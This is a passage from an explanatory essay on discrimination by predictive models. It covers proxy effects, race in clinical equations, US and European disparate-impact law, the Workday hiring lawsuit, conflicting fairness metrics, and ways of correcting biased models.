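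When Huang and Hooker added the racial make-up of the postcode to their regression, the estimated effect of risk on price changed by more than 10 per cent for 16 of the 34 companies. The largest change was 22.2 per cent. The usual statistical test would have flagged none of them, because it treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same quotes. Huang and Hooker's corrected test found a statistically significant change for all 34.

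This doesn't show that 16 insurers were using risk as a proxy for race. The risk measure was a state-wide statistic from 2012–2014, not a variable from the insurers' own models, and the quotes dated from 2017. The only other factor in the regression was whether the postcode was in Chicago. The data may have left out legitimate reasons for higher prices, as the industry argued when ProPublica published its analysis. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method, and a regulator with access to the insurers' own data could run a much better test.

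### The gap that remains

Even the corrected model gives people with *A* = 1 an average score of 23 per cent and everyone else 17. The remaining 6 points are there because people with *A* = 1 are more often new to their jobs, and new employees default more often whatever their group. (It is a coincidence of these figures that the proxy effect was also 6 points.)

*Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) gives an example with three groups of equal size and eight price levels, from 88 to 116. Each person's price depends only on her risk. All three groups include people at every price level, but one has more low-risk people and another has more high-risk people, so the groups pay different prices on average.

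Lindholm and colleagues construct a case in which the protected characteristic provides no information about claims once the insurer knows the other variables, so there is no proxy effect to remove. The resulting price still fails three popular tests of fairness between groups. The first test requires prices to have the same distribution in each group. The second requires this among people with the same claims. The third requires claims to have the same distribution in each group among people who pay the same price. They call the result puzzling and conclude that such tests may be too restrictive for insurance.

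Their example shows that removing proxy effects is a different aim from equalising results, but not that it is the only aim that matters. If people with *A* = 1 are new to their jobs because employers dismiss them first, the corrected model passes on the effects of that discrimination.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known attempt to fix a model by neutralising proxies took place at Amazon. Dastin (2018) describes it in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. A team at the company began building programs in 2014 to review job applications, and the tool gave candidates one to five stars. By 2015, the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

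Amazon's hiring tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms as neutral, but the people who spoke to Reuters said this did not guarantee that the tool would not discriminate in other ways. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs and which anyone drawing up a red list would be unlikely to include.

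Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* says this was because the company could not rule out other forms of discrimination. But Arab News (2018), in its version of the Reuters story, reported that the tool was also returning results almost at random, so it may not have been worth keeping even without the bias.

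The correction formula would not necessarily have fixed such a tool. Suppose a program learns from the decisions of past recruiters who marked down anyone from a women's college because they disliked those colleges. Attending one then affects the recruiters' ratings beyond what it reveals about sex, and the formula would preserve that effect as if it were legitimate. The formula can separate *X* from *A*, but it cannot correct a flawed target variable, which in this case is the recruiters' ratings.

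### When leaving out the variable hurts the group

Some researchers argue that keeping *A* from affecting the score is often the wrong aim, even for someone who mainly wants to help a disadvantaged group. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that an institution should make the most accurate predictions it can, using race if that helps, and pursue fairness only in the decisions it bases on them, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. In a college admissions example, they found that including race in the predictions could increase both equity and efficiency.

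The aware model has an advantage when a variable predicts the outcome differently in different groups. Knowing only that one group does better on average is not enough. In the lending example, belonging to the group with *A* = 1 adds 10 points to every member's risk, so the aware and unaware models rank the members of each group in the same order. A bank that set a separate threshold for each group could make the same decisions with either model.

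Suppose that most white applicants to a college have had expensive coaching for the admissions test and most Black applicants have not. The test score then reveals less about the white applicants. If most applicants are white, an unaware model might give the test a weight of 0.3 and school grades 0.7, when equal weights would predict better for Black applicants. Take two Black applicants with these marks out of 100:

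| | Test | Grades | Unaware score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 70 | 80 | 77 | 75 |
| Applicant 2 | 80 | 75 | 76.5 | 77.5 |

A college with one place left for these two applicants would choose the wrong one if it used the unaware model. An aware model could help it admit the same number of Black students while choosing those most likely to do well.

*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) similarly concludes that leaving out group membership makes predictions less certain, which can widen disparities in error rates.

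The effect of removing the variable varies in practice. In *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, Sanchez (2025) found that leaving out race and ethnicity did not introduce notable bias into predictions of first-year college grades and might even make them fairer. The report comes from ACT, which sells an admissions test and has an interest in the result because the report favours traditional models that use ACT scores. But the finding is plausible, because including race adds little if test scores and grades predict about equally well in every group. It is also consistent with the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, who show only that including race can help.

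### Race in kidney tests

Doctors have had to decide whether to remove race from formulas that affect treatment, including one that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. Measuring this directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level suggests poor kidney function, but a muscular person can have a high level and healthy kidneys.

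According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, the first widely used equation for estimating kidney function, published in 1999, included race because its developers believed that Black people had more muscle on average. It therefore gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a white patient with the same creatinine level, age and sex. The paper calls this belief a misconception without good evidence and says it led to decades of overestimates for Black patients. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* adds that the overestimates may have delayed these patients' referrals to specialists and for transplants.

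In this case, race was itself a proxy for a permitted variable, muscle mass. The best solution would be to measure something that indicates kidney function more directly. Some newer equations use cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, either alone or with creatinine. A 2021 equation simply leaves race out.

*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, a study of 21,617 adults in Amsterdam, compared the 2021 equation with its 2009 predecessor. The new equation gave lower estimates of kidney function for participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin and slightly higher ones for other groups. This would be expected of an unaware model, which replaces separate estimates with something closer to a common average. *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the study, puts the decrease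 at roughly 9 to 10 units, on a scale where a result below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease.

The change modestly increased the number of people of African ancestry who counted as having kidney disease, but the equations agreed about nearly everyone in the study. Most participants were probably too far from the cut-off for the change to matter. The study compared the equations with each other, not with direct measurements of filtration, so it can't show which one is more accurate for Black patients. A lower estimate helps someone who needs treatment early, but it can also lead to an unnecessary diagnosis.

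### Race as a correction for poorer data

In another area of medicine, removing race would probably harm Black patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines predictions of colorectal cancer, which doctors can use to decide whom to screen. People whose relatives have had the disease are at higher risk, but records of family history are less complete for Black patients. A Black patient with no recorded family history may have relatives whose cancer nobody diagnosed or wrote down.

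The researchers used data on 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69 per cent of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9 versus 8.4 per cent) and more likely to say that they did not know (7.2 versus 4.4 per cent). Yet a slightly higher proportion of them developed the disease within ten years. A reported family history multiplied the odds of developing it by 1.74 among white participants but made almost no difference among Black participants (a factor of 0.98).

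A model without race has to use the same factor for family history for everyone, and in the researchers' model that factor was 1.26. This was too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. The model also underestimated Black participants' risk overall. When the researchers added race and let the effect of family history differ by race, Black participants made up 74.4 per cent of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1 per cent. If doctors used the model with race to offer screening, more Black patients would get it.

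Accuracy improved much less. A common measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who developed cancer above one who did not. For Black participants, this probability rose only from 0.608 to 0.611, where a coin toss would score 0.5. Both models were therefore poor at identifying which individuals would develop cancer, and race mainly corrected the average level of risk for each group. The researchers accept that incomplete records may not explain the whole difference, since access to screening and other factors also affect cancer rates. Their results did hold up when they controlled for education, income and insurance.

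Applying the lender's correction here would average the predictions over the two races and again give Black patients scores that were too low. The bank has a reason to ignore the extra 10 points of risk associated with *A*, because using them would deny people loans on account of their group. In cancer screening, a higher score helps a patient get the screening she needs.

But Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may perpetuate disparities if the model predicts a biased outcome. For example, the hospital spent less on Black patients, so adding race to its program that predicted cost would probably have lowered their scores and made it harder for them to get extra care.

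## When is a model without forbidden variables unlawful because of its results?

A company that keeps sex out of its hiring program can still face a claim of indirect discrimination (disparate impact in US law) if the program rejects women much more often than men. The employer defends a variable mainly by showing that it predicts good work, so accuracy matters here, although it was no defence in *Manhart*.

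Suppose 80 men and 40 women apply to an employer that can interview 54 people. Its program scores their skills and deducts points for gaps in their work history, which more of the women have. It picks 40 men (50 per cent) and 14 women (35 per cent).

### *Griggs* and the three steps

The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black workers more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation."

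In 1989, the Court made such claims harder to win by requiring workers to persuade a judge that a practice was unjustified. Congress moved that burden to employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote the doctrine into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that criticises the doctrine, sets out the resulting steps:

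1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity."
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

A rejected woman in our example would first have to show that the deduction for gaps caused the difference. She could ask an expert to run the program again without the deduction. If the program then picked 37 men and 17 women, the rates would be about 46 and 43 per cent, so the deduction would account for most of the difference. Isolating a cause is harder when a model combines hundreds of variables. The 1991 Act lets a claimant challenge a whole decision process as one practice if she shows that nobody can separate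 its parts for analysis.

The employer would then need evidence that people with gaps do the job less well. The program's accuracy helps show this only if its target variable measures job performance and not, say, whom past managers chose to interview.

Even if gaps predict performance, the woman could point to a short test of the actual work that predicts it equally well and rejects fewer women. For a predictive model, the alternative may be another version of the same model.

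### The four-fifths rule

The 1991 Act does not say how big a difference must be. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines with a simple test. One divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group. If the result is below four-fifths, federal agencies generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the ratio is

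35% / 50% = 0.70,

so the program fails the test.

But the result depends on very few people. If the program had picked two more women, their rate would have been 40 per cent, which is exactly four-fifths of 50. Chance could also explain the difference. Even if the program favoured neither sex, a gap at least this large would appear about 12 per cent of the time with so few applicants.

When there are many applicants, the rule can miss a difference that is almost certainly not due to chance. Suppose a large employer's program picks 4,000 of 8,000 men (50 per cent) and 1,800 of 4,000 women (45 per cent) for interviews. The ratio is 0.90, so the program passes. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times, and 200 more women would have got interviews if women had been picked at the men's rate.

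The choice between counting passes and counting failures also matters. If 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, which suggests little disparity, but women fail five times as often as men.

The guidelines allow for some of this. Under them, a smaller difference can still count if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. An employer can therefore pass the four-fifths test and still lose in court, or fail it and still justify its program.

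### The European test

EU and UK law apply similar tests but put more of the burden of proof on the decision-maker. Once a claimant shows that a rule puts her group at a particular disadvantage, the decision-maker must prove that the rule is a suitable and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. British judges also weigh the importance of the aim against the harm to the group.

In the UK, a claimant does not need to know why a rule disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test to qualify for promotion, and the pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was about 40 per cent of the white rate. Nobody could explain the difference. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants only had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, and the employer could still try to justify it. The ruling helps people challenge a predictive model,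 because they may be able to count its rejections even if they cannot see how it works.

A European employer has to address alternatives to its rule as part of its defence, because a rule is not necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. In the United States, the claimant has to find and prove an alternative. British courts do not accept saving money as a sufficient aim by itself, whereas American courts can reject an alternative just because it costs more.

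### The American dispute

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order, which the Justice Department quotes in its announcement of the later opinion, objected to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The EEOC then asked the department's Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission had interpreted them. On 9 June 2026, the office replied that they were not. It reasoned roughly as follows:

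1. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to pressure private employers into doing so.
2. Nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others.
3. An employer that may be liable for such differences, whatever its intentions, can protect itself by making decisions by race.
4. So a law that punishes effects alone pressures employers to discriminate.

The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did best. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results, so the successful candidates lost their chance of promotion. They sued and won, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the exam.

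The Office of Legal Counsel proposed three changes that would turn disparate-impact liability into a way of detecting hidden intentional discrimination. It did not conclude that courts should abolish the doctrine. The table compares the Office's reading of each step with the 1991 Act and with European law.

| Step | 1991 Act | Office's reading | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Claimant proves that a particular practice causes the difference | Same, but even the initial complaint must contain facts that make the cause plausible | Claimant shows a particular disadvantage |
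| Justification | Employer proves that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | Practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid purpose; courts presume that common tests are job related | Decision-maker proves a legitimate aim and proportionate means |
| Alternative | Gives the claimant another way to win if the employer justifies the practice | Claimant must prove an equally effective one in every case | Decision-maker shows that less harmful means would not do |

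The change to justification would probably decide the hiring example. Suppose gaps in work history are only weakly related to performance. Under the 1978 guidelines, the employer would need a formal study of whether gaps predict good work. On the office's reading, it would be enough that an employer could rationally prefer people who have worked steadily. The office also says that the employer's view should prevail if the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is reasonably debatable.

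The office has a fair complaint about the paperwork the guidelines require. It counts 34 essential requirements for documenting one kind of study, and notes that employers rely on long technical handbooks to understand them. The guidelines excuse employers from these studies if their practices have no adverse impact. But as the office points out, an employer often can't know whether its practices have an adverse impact until it has compared its results by race and sex.

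*Griggs* itself poses a difficulty for the office, because the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office answers that there was still a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. These facts make the lower courts' finding look doubtful, but the Supreme Court did not rely on them to reject it. It said that Congress had aimed the law at the *consequences* of employment practices, not only at motives.

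In an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the office has invented a conflict with the Constitution. They say that Title VII does not require racial proportions and that the office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. In their view, the doctrine encourages employers to remove barriers that exclude people arbitrarily.

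*Ricci* supports the office's claim that some employers feel this pressure, but it also shows that an employer that gives in can lose in court. One case can't show how common such reactions are. An employer that sees a ratio of 0.70 might secretly favour women, which would be illegal, or it might ask whether gaps in work history matter for the job. Supporters of the doctrine want employers to ask that question, and few employers would ask it without some reason to look at their results.

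Kim and Johnson also have the better argument about the text. Title VII explicitly mentions disparate impact, requires the employer to prove business necessity, and treats an employer's refusal to adopt an alternative as a separate way to establish liability. The office's requirement of an alternative in every case is hard to reconcile with that text. The best support for the office's position is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. That section differs from Title VII in subject and wording, but the decision suggests that the Court might read Title VII more narrowly too.

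Outcomes matter especially for predictive models because the models have no intentions. If disparate-impact law serves only to detect hidden motives, a program that reproduces old prejudices without anyone's knowledge would usually be lawful, as long as it predicts something an employer could reasonably care about.

### What the opinion leaves in place

Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel do not bind courts. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that this opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private lawsuits or claims under state law. The opinion also does not address age discrimination. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims by older workers in 2005, but under a weaker test that only requires an employer to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

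In December 2025, the Justice Department also rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which bans race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, because it thinks that law covers only intentional discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from its credit rules in November 2025, and the federal housing department did the same for its own rules in January 2026. The housing department can't abolish the doctrine by itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. In the same decision, the Court warned that liability for statistical differences alone would raise serious constitutional questions.

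Several states have moved in the other direction:

- **California.** Since October 2025, state regulations have spelled out how employment discrimination law applies to automated systems. A court may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, and how well.
- **Illinois.** Since January 2026, employers have not been allowed to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics.
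- **New Jersey.** Regulations adopted in December 2025 set out the disparate-impact test for employment, housing and lending, and cover automated tools.
- **Colorado.** The 2024 law that President Trump's December 2025 order criticised was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to June.

A national employer whose program satisfies the federal government may therefore still be liable in some of the states where it hires.

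### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched American case on hiring programs is against a software company, Workday, rather than an employer. Employers use Workday's system to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and got a rejection less than an hour later. He says another job had much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for the same company. His CV names Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so a program could infer his race and sex without having either as an input.

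Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was not covered by federal employment discrimination law. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) rejected this defence at the first stage, when a court must assume the claimant's factual allegations are true. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents. On Mobley's account, Workday's customers had handed it a traditional task of employers, deciding which applicants to reject and which to consider further. Lin held that it made no difference that software did this work instead of a person.

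Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a program that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know it does this. The employers would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But she rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not sufficiently alleged that Workday finds workers for employers.

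Lin also dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated intentionally, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The lawsuit has continued as a disparate impact case.

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. One disputed Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and grades the match from "strong" to "low". Workday said it did not recommend or screen out anyone. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) states that a tool can take part in a decision without making the final rejection. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this preliminary step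 a "low bar", and Lin said she could reverse it once there was more evidence.

Three more claimants joined in their own names, and the case now also includes claims of sex discrimination. In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, HR Dive reported. In July, she refused to let the company appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

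Her ruling of 22 June 2026, about two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, dealt with other questions. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed claims under California law, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a disability claim about proxies. One alleged proxy for illness was a gap in someone's employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim by an Asian American applicant on procedural grounds, so she did not decide whether the software disadvantaged Asian Americans.

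Evidence about the software's effects has been hard to get. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups. But on 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that the company did not have to give the claimants its bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, so attorney-client privilege protected it. The claimants need other evidence to show how the software affects different groups.

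On 14 September, the claimants asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. The class could be very large. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that the claimants cite testimony that Workday's recruiting system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, though its AI features did not necessarily score all of them. With so many applications, even a tiny difference between groups would be statistically significant, so the court would also have to consider whether the difference was large enough to matter.

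Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the age group. It adds that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

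The company also says that the claimants describe the same experience, rejection or silence, with 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. If so, their stories can't show whether the features made a difference, because most applicants for most jobs get rejected anyway. A useful study would compare the gap between older and younger applicants, or between Black and white applicants, at employers that used the features with the same gap at similar employers that did not.

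Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools disadvantage any protected group, whether Workday acted as its customers' agent, or whether the tools measure something that the jobs require. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, but its chair welcomed the Justice Department's opinion in June 2026. If Lin adopted the opinion's reading of Title VII, the race and sex claims would become much harder to win, but the reading would not apply to the age claim, which falls outside Title VII.

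## How can a model be corrected, and may the forbidden variable be used to do it?

An employer whose hiring model rejects too many women can try to correct the model before anyone sues. To find out whether a correction works, the employer has to compare the results for men and women, so it needs to know each applicant's sex, the variable it kept out of the model. Whether it may use that variable depends on how it does so. But first the employer has to decide what a corrected model would look like, and the most popular standards conflict with one another.

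### Three standards that conflict

Suppose a program labels some defendants as having a high risk of reoffending. *Equal selection rates* means that it labels the same share of each group. *Equal error rates* means that it labels the same share of each group among people who do not reoffend (the false positive rate), and likewise among people who do (the detection rate). *Equal predictive value* means that the same share of labelled people in each group go on to reoffend.

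In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that equal error rates and equal predictive value are generally incompatible if one group reoffends more often than the other. Let *b* be the share of a group who reoffend (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *v* the predictive value. Out of *N* people, the program correctly labels *Nbd*. For every correct label there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the *N*(1 − *b*) people who do not reoffend gives

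false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *d*.

If *v* and *d* are the same for both groups but *b* is not, the false positive rates must differ. The table gives an invented example with 600 people in each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 (50%) | 180 (30%) |
| Reoffenders with the label | 210 | 126 |
| Others with the label | 140 | 84 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 70% |
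| Predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |
| Share of the group with the label | 58% | 35% |

The formula holds however the program works, so a better algorithm cannot remove the conflict unless its labels are never wrong. With good enough data, the developers could lower the false positive rate in Group 1 to 20 per cent and still detect 70 per cent of reoffenders. But the label would then be right 78 per cent of the time in Group 1 and only 60 per cent of the time in Group 2.

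### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict was behind the best-known dispute over a predictive model. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS, the risk tool in the *Loomis* case. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated higher risk. COMPAS's maker replied that its scores predicted equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because Black defendants in the data had a higher rate of rearrest.

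The arithmetic does not show which standard matters more. A judge who reads a score needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble can complain that, among people like him, Black defendants were more likely to be wrongly labelled high risk. But the false positive rate also depends on who else is in the group. If police began to arrest many more low-risk people from one group, its false positive rate would fall, even though the program would treat every individual as before.

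Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that both sides accepted rearrest as a measure of reoffending. The data record rearrests because nobody can observe who reoffends. By one estimate they cite, Black people make up 29 per cent of drug arrests in the United States but only 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users. If arrests exaggerate the difference in offending between two groups, the base rates are wrong, and a score that predicts rearrest equally well for both groups will overstate the risk of crime in the group that police arrest more readily.

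### A standard built from legal tests

None of the three standards asks *why* two groups get different scores, although courts usually want to know. Sargeant and Magnusson propose a measure based on UK law, which they call *conditional estimation parity*. In their view, the law can accept a real difference in risk between groups, but a company is responsible for errors in its estimates. Let *ε* be a person's estimated probability minus the true one, and let *L* stand for the legitimate variables, such as income and debts. The measure requires that

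E[*ε* | *L*, *A*] = E[*ε* | *L*],

so that among people with the same legitimate variables, the average error is the same in every group.

UK lenders may use age to assess risk. Suppose that among applicants with the same income and debts, 10 per cent of the young and 6 per cent of the old will default. A model that scores them at 10 and 6 per cent passes the test, even though it rates the young as riskier, because both scores match the actual default rates. A model that scores them at 14 and 6 per cent fails because it overstates the risk of the young by 4 points. A model that scores everyone at 8 per cent also fails, because it understates the risk of the young and overstates that of the old.

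The measure works less well for sex. If men and women with the same income and debts really did default at different rates, only a model that used sex could satisfy the measure, but the law forbids lenders to use it. Sargeant and Magnusson avoid the problem, as they did in the Finnish case, by treating sex as playing no part in the true process that leads to default.

The other difficulty is that nobody can observe a true probability. A lender can compare average scores with average defaults in each group, but it has no repayment records for people it refused. Sargeant and Magnusson also suggest checking whether the measured target differs more from the real one for some groups than for others, as it did when the hospital program used cost to measure illness.

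### Permitted and forbidden causes

Another approach traces the routes by which a characteristic affects a score. In the earlier lending example, the two groups' average default rates were 16 points apart. Ten of those points came directly from *A* and six came through employment, because people with *A* = 1 were more often new to their jobs.

A path-specific causal measure requires someone to mark each route from group membership to the score as permitted or forbidden. It then estimates the score an applicant would have had if she had belonged to the other group, changing only the effects that run through forbidden routes. If only the direct route is forbidden, the 6-point gap left by the correction formula is allowed to remain. If employers dismiss people with *A* = 1 first, a regulator might also forbid the route through employment, and then the whole gap must be removed.

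Data cannot show which routes are acceptable. They may not even show which routes exist, because something the bank never recorded could affect both employment and default. Sargeant and Magnusson explain, however, that a British court asks whether the decision would have been different but for the characteristic, and does not require a complete account of the causes.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used simpler causal methods on ProPublica's data. They matched or reweighted defendants so that the groups they compared were alike in other recorded respects, and found that Black defendants' risk scores were still 12 to 19 per cent higher. They concluded that race causes higher scores. But COMPAS does not take race as an input, so the remaining difference probably comes from inputs that are missing from ProPublica's data. Some of these may be proxies for race, and others may be legitimate predictors.

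### Where to intervene

Once a company has chosen a standard, it can change the data, the training, the choice of model or the threshold. The table shows the latest point at which each method uses the protected characteristic, and how risky the method seems under American discrimination law.

| Change | Example | Latest use of the characteristic | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Remove biased performance reviews | Testing | Low |
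| Target variable | Predict illness, not cost | Testing | Low |
| Training | Penalise gaps between groups | Training | Unsettled |
| Choice of model | Pick the equally accurate model with the smallest gap | Testing | Fairly low, but disputed |
| Threshold | Accept lower scores from one group | The decision itself | High |

The simplest way to correct a model is to change its data. Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of restaurant inspections. Researchers found that programs that used customers' complaints and online reviews to choose which restaurants to inspect unfairly burdened Asian restaurants, because the complaints reflected stereotypes about cleanliness. A city could leave the complaints out. In other cases, a developer might collect more data about a group with few records, or give its records more weight.

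During training, a developer can change what the learning algorithm minimises. If *E* is the average error and *G* the gap between the groups' average scores, the algorithm can minimise *E* + *λG*, where a higher *λ* puts more weight on closing the gap. The algorithm needs to know each person's group to calculate *G*, but the finished model does not need this information. A related method trains a second program to predict people's group from their scores, and penalises the model when those predictions are accurate.

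As a side effect of these methods, a hiring model that is not given applicants' sex but must select women as often as men may start to reward anything typical of women's CVs. This might help a man who once worked in a mostly female occupation and hurt a woman with a typically male career. Some researchers therefore think that such a model still treats people differently by sex, only less accurately than if it used sex openly.

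Choosing between models is possible because many different models can be about equally accurate. Two programs that are each wrong about 150 applicants in 1,000 may be wrong about different people, and one of them may reject far fewer women. A developer can train hundreds of versions without using sex, test them all, and keep the one with the smallest gap. (With so many candidates, the winner will partly have been lucky, so she should check it again on new data.)

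Changing the threshold is the most direct method. The employer in the earlier example picked 40 of 80 men and 14 of 40 women for interviews. With a lower cut-off for women and a higher one for men, it could pick 36 men and 18 women, or 45 per cent of each. Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that group-specific thresholds, sometimes combined with randomisation, can also equalise error rates. In either case, the employer has to know each applicant's sex when it decides.

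### What American law allows

In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to forbid employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-off scores, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Kim notes that a program that only reads CVs might not count as a test, and that the ban does not cover lending or other decisions. But she expects courts to object to separate cut-offs in those cases too if the aim is to reach fixed proportions.

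Whether the law also forbids the other methods depends on what counts as discrimination. Kim argues that the law forbids treating a person worse because of race, but not knowing about race or caring about racial gaps. She therefore disagrees with scholars who assume that any use of race in building a model is discrimination and then look for an exception that allows it. She cites a case in which an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse group of applicants, and a man sued after a woman was chosen over him. The court rejected his claim because having to compete with more people was not a harm the law recognised.

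Kim also argues that a white applicant who sues over a race-aware model must show that race caused him to lose something, but there was no single correct model against which to measure his loss. Developers choose between many data sets, variables and methods, and chance also affects the result. In one study, removing a single person from the training data often changed the outcome for someone else. A rejected applicant therefore cannot easily show that he would have succeeded if the developer had ignored race.

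This argument is persuasive when a developer removes unreliable data or chooses a better target before a model is finished. It is weaker when a company has a finished model, finds a racial gap and switches to another, because the company can run both models on the same applicants and list everyone who would have succeeded under the first. The losers are just as easy to identify with separate thresholds, and in the example they are the four men who ranked 37th to 40th.

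*Ricci*, the case about New Haven's promotion exam for firefighters, supports part of Kim's distinction. Kim reads the decision as protecting the expectations of candidates who had already spent time and money preparing. The Supreme Court said that employers may consider *before* a test how to make it fair to people of all races. It also seemed to approve of the city's efforts to do so, including its consultation of a disproportionate number of minority firefighters in designing the exam. On this reading, an employer can change its program for future applicants more safely than it can discard scores people have already earned.

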